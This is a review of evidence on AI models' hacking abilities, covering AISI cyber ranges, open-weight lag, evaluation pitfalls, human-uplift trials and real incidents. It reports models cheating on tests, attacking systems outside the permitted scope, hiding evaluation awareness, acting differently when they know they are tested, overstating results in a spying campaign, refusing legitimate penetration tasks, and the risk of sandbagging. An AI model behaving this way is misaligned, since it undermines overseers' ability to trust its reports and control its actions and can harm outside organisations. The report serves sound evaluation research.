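On 8 December, a week after the Zero Energy results, AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares two weaker models on three new ranges with stronger security measures than AISI's earlier ones. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, represented the best closed models of that month. The paper describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, as the first open-weight model to reach this level.

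One of the new ranges, Doing Life, is a small company network that AISI hardened to meet baseline security guidance. For example, every machine runs real-time antivirus software, and AISI disabled the weaker login methods. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that Kimi completed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Doing Life Advanced, Kimi succeeded once. Neither model completed Zero Energy.

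A difference of one success in ten attempts is not evidence that Kimi is the better attacker, and AISI claims only that the two models are comparable. Comparing the ranges is more useful. Both models could sometimes get through a small network with baseline protections, but both failed on the one that AISI had designed more carefully. On this evidence, good security design still stopped the best closed models of June 2026, even with nobody defending the network, but the Astra results show that it did not stop the best models of that autumn.

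The comparison does not show how today's leading developers rank against each other, because Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model and came out months before the two Astra models. AISI has said it expects to test leading models from other companies on Zero Energy. Until it does, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's current models are unusually good at this or were just the first AISI tried.

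Both models used the same agent software and tools, and neither had internet access. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards but tested Kimi as released, through Moonshot's online service. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not need to trick or alter it. Mythos 5's score therefore reflects what it could do if someone removed its safeguards, while Kimi's reflects what a member of the public could have got from it immediately, given suitable agent software and a connection to the target network.

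Each successful Kimi run cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. The $42 leaves out failed attempts. If those cost about the same as successful ones, an attacker who succeeds 3 times in 10 would spend about $140 for each network taken over. Almost anyone could afford either amount, but the $140 estimate assumes that the attacker can keep starting again unnoticed.

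Moonshot had tried to make the model less useful for hacking. The company said in its launch announcement that it had measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Nobody outside Moonshot can tell how well the model would have done without the reduction, but AISI's results show that it still had a good deal of hacking ability. One possible reason is that attacking a network can also call for other skills, and a model may not need to write a new exploit if the network has other weaknesses. Reducing a skill is also different from training a model to refuse, and Kimi did not refuse any of these tasks.

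### How far open-weight models lag behind

AISI estimates the lag by finding the earlier closed model that an open-weight model matches, then counting the months between their releases. The first four comparisons in this table lie behind its July estimate of 4 to 7 months, and the fifth is from December:

| Open-weight model | Kind of test | Closed model used for comparison | Time between releases |
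|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Single tasks | Matched Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Matched Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Single tasks | Matched Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new ranges | Matched Claude Mythos 5 | About 4 months |

In July, open-weight models lagged further behind on ranges than on single tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by more than 7 months on The Last Ones, since it did worse than a model that was 7 months older and had not been among the best at hacking even then. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. The open-weight models had nearly caught up on individual skills but had more trouble sustaining a long attack. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has only a few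 ranges but many single tasks. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open-weight models, since it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them.

Low prices did not make up for this difficulty. At the advertised rates, a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run cost as much as about 70 runs of DeepSeek's model. Repetition helps when a model succeeds occasionally, as Mythos Preview did, but does little when every run gets stuck well short of the goal.

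At that time, it was unclear whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring, and AISI warned that its estimate could not settle the question. The first test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, later in July, did not suggest that they soon would. In the joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 performed significantly below the leading models on The Last Ones. NIST reported that on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit browser flaws, Kimi K3 could not use any of the 41 flaws to run its own code, while the most capable models did so with 20 on average.

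Three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model newer than either Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. Maier writes that K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in Moonshot's further training. AISI reported the two Kimi models' results on different ranges, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But something similar happened between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, where more work on an existing model was enough to change the results. An open-weight model's poor result on a range may therefore be a weak predictor of what its developer will release a few months later.

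AISI concluded in December that the gap had "broadly held" while openly available models had become more capable. The length of the gap depends slightly on whether it is measured to a model's release or to the publication of its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, about four months after Mythos 5, but did not publish the weights until November. The later date matters more for defenders, because until then Moonshot could still have restricted or withdrawn the model. By that measure, defenders had about five months between when this level of ability appeared in a closed model and when it became available in one that nobody can recall.

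GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026. If the lag of 4 to 7 months also applies to the newest models, an open-weight model could complete Zero Energy between about January and April 2027. This is a rough extrapolation from a handful of models. The jump to Astra's level might be harder to copy than earlier ones, or developers might not publish the weights of a model that can do this. But organisations that rely on the safeguards of closed models to keep such attacks rare probably have months rather than years to strengthen their networks.

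## Why a test score can mislead

A score such as 3 in 10 on The Last Ones depends on the test as well as the model. A model can score too high by getting round a task instead of solving it. It can score too low because it ran out of tokens, had poor tools, refused to take part or held back. Even a flawless test gives an imprecise result if the testers run it only ten times.

### Models that break the rules

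In a hacking test, a model is supposed to break into one system and leave everything else alone, but models don't always stay within that limit. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. The term does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

AISI used an AI monitor to read the record of each run, including the model's reasoning and actions, and flag any run in which the model broke the rules. AISI checked the monitor against examples that people had identified. The monitor still misses some cases, so AISI treats the resulting rates of rule-breaking as lower bounds.

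All five models tested by Britain's safety institute (AISI) cheated in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the test software for the answer. AISI's *Incident Report* describes another case that month, in which agents acted against outside people and organisations. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model has a large influence.

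These rates count attempts, so they don't measure how much cheating raised the scores. If all 67 of GPT-5.4's attempts had worked unnoticed, in runs it would otherwise have failed, its pass rate would have been 14.1 percentage points too high. That is the most the detected cases could have added. Cheating probably had almost no effect on AISI's published scores, because its staff also review the transcripts by hand and know of no successful cheating in the results they report. Scores deserve less trust when testers don't check for cheating.

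The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart within NIST, reviewed older test records and found that models had passed by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench. They found published Cybench answers online, and on CVE-Bench they produced the required effect on the target without using the flaw they were supposed to exploit. CAISI also found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. But several models found loopholes in the same few CVE-Bench tasks. Because that analysis covered only 15 tasks, one faulty task could change a model's score by almost 7 percentage points.

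Testers also have to decide how to score a run in which they catch a model cheating. METR (2026) tried three ways when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, here meaning the length of task that the model would complete half the time:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
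| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It usually counts the runs as failures, which understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for exploiting the test. Real attackers don't have to follow rules, but a loophole in a tester's scoring software would not help them attack a company.

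Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. In AISI's experiments, models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning was not much more reliable. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends having several AI reviewers compare each transcript with the intended solution, and having people confirm what the reviewers flag. CAISI also rewrote unclear rules and restricted internet access. Agents can still install software and visit approved sites during its cyber tests, because a complete ban would block legitimate methods and could make the score too low.

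Testers' mistakes can inflate a score without any cheating. The setup error on Zero Energy gave the models what Thesis9 calls a head start, and repeating the test with the same setup would not have revealed the error.

### Budgets and tools

AISI and Irregular have measured how much tests with small token budgets understate what models can do. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last. A run with the 50 million limit still cost only about $10 on average, and the expense comes from repeating many tasks many times.

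Small token budgets distort results most on long tasks, because agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July, reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. On single tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon at 80% reliability from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since it exceeds the length of the suite's longest task.

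For models from the previous year, these horizons grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If that also held for the whole period since late 2024, AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months would fall to about 3 months.

More tokens help an agent most when it can check its own work, for example by testing whether an exploit runs, and much less when it gets no feedback. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI therefore recommends publishing a curve of scores at different token budgets, as it does for The Last Ones.

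Irregular has proposed another guide, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at very small budgets because almost nothing works, then falls, then rises again once extra tokens only prolong runs that will fail anyway. Testing at the budget where it is lowest shows most of what the model can do without much waste. The measure also helps in judging what an attack would cost. The earlier estimate of $140 for each network that Kimi K3.1 Pro takes over is a cost per success.

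Weak agent software lowers a model's score, as a small budget does. Beam's developer tested the model on 50 of Irregular's capture-the-flag challenges and acknowledged in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that better software would probably have raised its scores. AISI's time-horizon estimates also rely on simple agent software, which is another reason they understate what a well-equipped attacker could achieve.

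### Refusals and holding back

A model that refuses a task fails it, however capable it is. Since GPT-6 Astra refuses forbidden hacking requests much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol does, a test with safeguards on could rank Astra lower even though it is the stronger model. Testers avoid this by asking developers for versions without safeguards. For example, OpenAI gave METR both the final version of Sol and a version METR calls "railfree".

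A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied whether testers would notice. One team trained models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones.

Current models can often recognise that they are being tested, which they would have to do before deliberately underperforming on a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. Testers who rely on models to disclose their awareness would therefore miss most cases in which a model recognises a test.

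Much less is known about how this awareness affects models' behaviour. In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour, Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company had not reported the size or direction of the effect.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt included a sentence mentioning that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely changed the previous version's behaviour. The evidence is weak because the work took a couple of days and did not involve hacking, and this comparison used only one task. If the pattern holds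 more widely, tests may understate how often models break rules in ordinary use.

None of these results shows a leading model deliberately failing a hacking test. A model can't get a perfect score while holding back, so holding back is not a concern for the Astra results on Zero Energy. It matters more when a model fails and its developer is reassured by the result. Deliberate failures may become harder to catch, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that let overseers monitor a model are weakening.

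### What ten attempts can show

Suppose a model has a fixed chance of finishing a range, and each attempt is independent. Ten attempts give only a rough idea of that chance. Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval of true success rates compatible with the result.

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to about 65%. At the lower rate, a model would get 3 or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper rate it would get 3 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. When every attempt succeeds, only the lower limit matters. A model with success rate *p* completes 12 attempts out of 12 with probability *p*^12, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 78%.

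| Result | Successes | Compatible true rates (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Above 78% (one-sided) |
| A model that fails every attempt | 0 of 10 | Below 26% (one-sided) |

The first two intervals overlap substantially. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. Some of the evidence that the newer version was better comes from other results. For example, it completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first version had never finished it.

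The last row matters for safety decisions because a model that fails ten times in a row could still succeed about once in every four attempts, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

The choice of which runs to count also has a large effect in samples this small. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs on Zero Energy, which puts the lower limit on its success rate at about 76%. If AISI had counted the twelfth run as a failure, that limit would have been 66%. Leaving that run out was reasonable because an unrelated fault had stopped it.

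Measuring a 30% success rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 80 attempts. A full run of The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 cost $85, so 80 would cost about $6,800, which is little compared with the importance of the answer. But 80 attempts on one network would not show how much success rates vary between networks. When AISI estimates time horizons, it accounts for both kinds of uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the tasks as well as the runs. It has too few ranges to do the same with them.

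### The dispute over Mythos Preview

An argument about Claude Mythos Preview involved several of these problems. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it said the model was much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws. It also started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in credits to secure their software.

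Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. According to gentic.news, AISI measured GPT-5.5 at 71.4% on expert tasks and Mythos Preview at 68.6%. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. These differences are too small to show which model was better. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose explainer about Mythos had been criticised as too alarmist, answered the title question of his *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* with "50/50".

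In its June review of the public evidence, Epoch AI considered exploiting flaws separately from finding them. On exploitation, it agreed with Anthropic. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months, and that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead.

Epoch AI gave two reasons why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's participants received a stronger one. Many of the first comparisons also used saturated tests, whereas newer tests such as ExploitBench clearly separated the two models.

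The evidence on finding flaws was weaker because no unsaturated benchmark measured this ability. Across 21 organisations, disclosures of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The security startup AISLE says that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it.

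Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Curl is a hard but unusual test, since earlier AI scanners may have left little to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, but it was a Glasswing partner and so not a neutral judge. Epoch AI concluded that the model's clearest advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

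Later results mostly support Anthropic's claim about exploitation. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) placed both the Mythos models and GPT-5.6 Sol far above the earlier trend, and cited AISI tests in which Mythos 5 and Sol consistently took over a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra then exceeded Sol by a wide margin. Because a second developer has reached and passed the same level, the original results are unlikely to be an artefact of Anthropic's testing or publicity. It also means Mythos Preview's lead lasted only a few months.

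The sceptics had a stronger case about well-defended targets. In April, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, later failed every attempt on the Zero Energy range. GPT-6 Astra beat that range, but Irregular reported only a meaningful risk to real systems, with no success against fully hardened ones. The later results also do not settle how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. To measure that, older and newer models would have to search the same code with the same budget.

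## Experiments that compare people with and without AI

How much an AI helps a person depends partly on what the person could do without it and how well they use it, so even an accurate score for the AI working alone doesn't measure that help. If a model can solve 70% of a set of tasks, a beginner who solves none of them alone could gain up to 70 percentage points, but would gain much less if they asked poor questions or couldn't recognise a wrong answer.

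*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted five biology tasks. Some participants had help from leading AI models, and the others had only the internet. The researchers chose models that did well on relevant biology benchmarks and had no safety filters. The models helped modestly with some steps but did not substantially increase the share of people who completed complex procedures.

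### How a randomised trial measures uplift

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who may use the AI. The two groups should then have similar skill and motivation on average, so if one group does better by more than chance can explain, the AI is the likely reason. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

Trials of AI are harder to run and interpret than most trials. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts with experience of such studies in cybersecurity, biosecurity and other fields. A developer may update a model during a trial, so that later participants use a different product. People in the control group may use AI anyway, because so much everyday software includes it. Participants also differ in how well they use AI. Users keep getting better at it, so a result can go out of date even if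 the model stays the same. They call the term "uplift" a misnomer, since some studies find that AI does not improve people's performance.

### RAND's trial

AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Participants were given challenges in network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had eight hours and used the models as chatbots, asking questions and then carrying out the work themselves.

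RAND measured whether participants could complete three whole attack chains, and compared novices with people who had a technical background:

| Outcome | Effect of AI on novices | Effect of AI on technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest chain | +18 percentage points | +5 percentage points |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI |
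| Speed of those who finished a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

The estimated effects on completing a chain were generally not statistically significant, nor were the differences in speed, so chance could plausibly explain them. RAND's summary groups the results by difficulty, not by area, and gives no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation shows how imprecise a trial of this size is. If 20% of 40 novices without AI finished the easiest chain, and 38% of 40 novices with AI did, the 95% interval for the uplift would run from slightly below zero to more than 35 percentage points. RAND's result is therefore compatible with either no effect on novices or a large one.

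The harder chains provide even less information about uplift. When almost everyone fails, a trial can't distinguish an AI that gives no help from one that gets people close to finishing. Novices gained most on the early questions in each chain. RAND thinks the AI gave them basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both, rather than simply improving their performance on every task.

The models' safeguards also reduced the measured effect. Half the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the help people could get from public products, unlike AISI's tests with safeguards disabled.

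Other studies disagree about who benefits most. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight simple tasks, and those who received AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. But IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that less-skilled teams did worse with AI in a three-day capture-the-flag competition run by the training company Hack The Box. Experienced teams that used AI agents completed many more challenges than similar teams without them. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, and only 120 of the 1,078 used AI agents, so the teams with AI may have differed from the rest in other ways.

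### How soon the result went out of date

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge, each in less than an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a process got stuck.

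This is strong evidence that the low success rates in the trial reflected the tools of 2025 rather than a lasting difficulty in the tasks. Both the models and the way people used them had changed. An agent carries out the steps itself, whereas a chatbot user has to understand each answer, act on it and report what happened, and a novice can fail at any of these points.

The new test did not include novices, however. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges, which is plausible but depends on the agent accepting the novice's requests. The test was also flawed because one model used progress that another had left behind on a target. And the challenges had no active defenders, which RAND's researchers recommend including in future tests.

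Since then, the two Astra models have beaten the much better protected Zero Energy network. RAND's trial is still useful evidence about how chatbots affected people in late 2025, but it is no longer a good reason to believe that AI gives unskilled attackers little help.

### AI agents and professional testers on the same network

If an agent can do the work alone, it also matters how it compares with skilled people. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents test the security of a large university's computer science network, with the university's permission. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. The researchers gave each professional $2,000 and an account with a student's access rights, and asked them to work for at least ten hours.

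The researchers tested six existing agents and two versions of ARTEMIS, an agent system they had built for the study. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model gives tasks to other models, with up to eight working at once. A separate component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The researchers counted only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's 16-hour runs, to match the time the professionals had.

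Every valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and for severity. The researchers rated how hard the flaw was to detect, *D*, and to exploit, *E*, on scales from 1 to 10. A tester who exploited the flaw earned *D* + *E* points, while one who only confirmed that it existed earned *D* − 0.2*E*. Severity added from 1 point for minor information to 8 for a critical flaw. A critical flaw with *D* = 3 and *E* = 4 would therefore earn 15 points if exploited and 10.2 if only confirmed.

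| Tester | Rank among 15 | Score | Valid reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 111.4 | 100% |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 2 | 95.2 | 82% |
| Second-best professional | 3 | 90.0 | 100% |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 53.2 | 55% |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 38.6 | 57% |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 19.4 | 80% |

The ranking leaves out three of the existing agents, which found nothing. Two refused the task and the third stalled early.

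The high rank of the better ARTEMIS version does not depend much on the scoring formula. That version would also have come second on severity alone, and third on technical difficulty alone. But the formula did not penalise false findings, which ARTEMIS submitted more often than people did. Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings. In practice, false findings waste an attacker's time and create more activity for defenders to notice.

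The ARTEMIS version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the average pay of an American penetration tester, and the version that cost $18 an hour came seventh. So the study does not show that an agent could match the best penetration testers at a third of the price. However, agents have since become cheaper and stronger, as GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy show.

GPT-5 scored almost three times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent, which shows how much the software around a model matters. On the Cybench capture-the-flag tasks, however, the two systems scored about the same, at 48.6% and 45.9%, probably because ARTEMIS mainly improves planning over long periods.

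ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces and missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found through one. It also tended to report a minor problem and move on when the same machine had a worse one. When the researchers gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. This suggests that it had more trouble noticing which flaws were worth pursuing than exploiting them.

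These results come from one network and a single run of each ARTEMIS version, which was too little data for Lin and colleagues to test for statistical significance. Most professional tests last one to two weeks, so a ten-hour test may have favoured an agent that can work on several machines at once. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The study therefore compares how well people and agents find flaws, but not how well they avoid defenders.

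*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, a smaller comparison by Wiz Research and Irregular, also found that agents had trouble choosing where to look. Three leading models from 2025 solved nine of ten challenges based on real incidents, for less than $10 per success. An experienced tester had solved all ten. When the researchers gave the agents a whole domain to search instead of one target, they solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

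In a real investigation of a security incident, an AI agent searched for an hour without finding the cause, and a person then found it in about five minutes. The person had an advantage, having watched the agent fail and started afresh, while the agent had received partial results and stuck to them.

### What people still add to an agent

The strongest recent evidence on people and agents working together comes from an experiment with 40 penetration testers. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, paired testers with similar experience and randomly chose one person in each pair to work with AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack their own copy of a simulated company network. Those with AI used Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is not among the strongest current models. The researchers also ran the same agent once without a human.

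| Result | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found flaws in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Attacked systems outside the permitted scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The tester with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. This is much clearer evidence of uplift than RAND obtained. The participants had more hacking experience than RAND's, and an agent did most of the work for them. The scoring also gave credit for each finding, whereas almost nobody in RAND's trial could complete the harder chains. However, AI did not help everyone equally, and the highest individual score, 158, came from someone working without it.

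The agent alone scored higher than the average person with AI, but it never got beyond the outer part of the network. It spent its time on an application that yielded many findings but no way further in. One participant's agent got stuck on the same application until the participant told it to try another, which led to the internal network. Another participant accepted the model's assessment that no options remained, and stopped. The researchers counted 1,131 interventions across all 20 people with AI, and 31% of these moved the agent to a different line of attack.

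This suggests that human direction helped, but one failed run is weak evidence that the agent could not have succeeded alone. Seven of the 20 people with AI also failed to get in, so an agent working alone with the same success rate would fail about 35% of the time. A stronger model might also need less direction.

Using AI also created extra work and risk. Reviewers had three times as many findings to check from people with AI, and rejected 25.5% of them, compared with about 19% from people without it. People with AI made 505 attempts to test systems outside the permitted scope, compared with 8 by those without it. A criminal would not care about the scope, but the result shows that putting a person in charge of an agent does not guarantee control over it.

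### Whether "uplift" still fits

Uplift can still be calculated when the person does very little. If a novice has no chance of breaking into a network alone and a 60% chance with an agent, the uplift is 60 percentage points, even if the agent does everything. The term is misleading only if readers take it to mean that the novice has become more skilled. When the novice would fail alone and the agent does all the work, testing the agent by itself gives a good estimate of uplift, provided that the novice can get it running and past its safeguards.

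Some people may make an AI agent less effective. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI models working alone often did better than novices who used them. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of a live capture-the-flag event, reports that teams gave more of the work to their AI assistant as the competition went on. Autonomous agents did better than most of the human teams and came second overall.

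A trial that compares only people with AI and people without it can't show whether the person helps or hinders the AI. The experiment by Yu and colleagues is more informative because it also tests the agent alone, though researchers would need to run the agent many times to estimate the person's contribution well.

The group without AI is also becoming less realistic. In a survey by the same researchers, 159 of 167 people with penetration-testing experience had used AI tools for that work in the past year. The respondents were volunteers, nearly all of them in mainland China, so the share may differ elsewhere. But for attackers who already use AI, the relevant measure is how much a new model adds to the ones they have. Low uplift by this measure would not mean that the attackers pose little danger, because their total ability could still be high.

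## Evidence from real systems

Ranges and controlled trials can't show how AI attackers perform against networks that people use and defend every day. That evidence comes from authorised tests in which organisations let a model attack their systems, from attacks by criminals and states, and from accidents in which a model under evaluation attacked systems outside the test.

Authorised tests leave good records, but the system's owner chooses the target and the rules. Defenders most need to know about real attacks, but outsiders see only fragments of them. The accidents of summer 2026 are unusual because the testers had logs of what the models did to organisations that had no warning.

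### Authorised tests

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test in which AISI used AI models to attack a separate copy of its research platform, which runs on a commercial cloud service. The copy had the same defences as the original but no real data. The test assumed compromise, so the attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access. The attacker's goals included reaching other researchers' data and stealing login details.

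One model found a way to reach other users' data for less than £150 in tokens. The path had five independent steps and needed no mistake or action from the victim. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the flaw. The result matters because nobody had planted the weakness and the platform belonged to an organisation that studies this kind of attack. Tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000, excluding staff time.

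AISI compared three ways of using a model to find flaws in the platform. Having a model read the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but an experienced engineer found that many were exaggerated or of no use to an attacker. A security researcher who directed a model and approved each of its actions found the five-step path, and an autonomous agent also found it without human direction.

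In the same exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of its more aggressive behaviour. The published results don't show whether a security team would have acted on those alerts in time.

A second British exercise covered more organisations but only one stage of an attack. According to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, teams from nine government organisations spent a month using AI models to search published government code for flaws. They reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. The critical flaws could have let outsiders bypass a login or run their own code, and the departments fixed them all. The code is public, so an attacker could have run a similar search at a similar price. However, the 407 findings include flaws that departments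 already knew about and had protected against, and people had to check what the models reported.

### Attacks by criminals and states

Attackers gave AI much more of the work during 2025. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic investigated. Early in 2025, a criminal with limited technical skill used a coding agent in an extortion campaign against 17 organisations in one month, demanding ransoms of up to $500,000. In November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used AI for 80 to 90% of the tactical operations in a spying campaign against targets including government agencies and technology companies. The AI found weaknesses, moved through networks and took data with little supervision, whereas people had been heavily involved in directing the extortion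 campaign.

The figure of 80 to 90% is hard to interpret because an agent that sends thousands of small requests will account for most of the actions in an operation even if people make the few decisions that matter most, such as whom to attack. Anthropic reported that the group tried about thirty targets and got into only a small number, and that Claude sometimes overstated its results or claimed to have login details that did not work. Outside security researchers objected that the company had not published the technical traces that other defenders would need to check its account. Anthropic also benefits when its models look capable, though news that spies are using its product could also damage its reputation. The case is good evidence that a state group handed much of an operation to an agent, but weaker evidence about the exact share. It doesn't show that the AI achieved anything the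 group's own staff could not have done more slowly.

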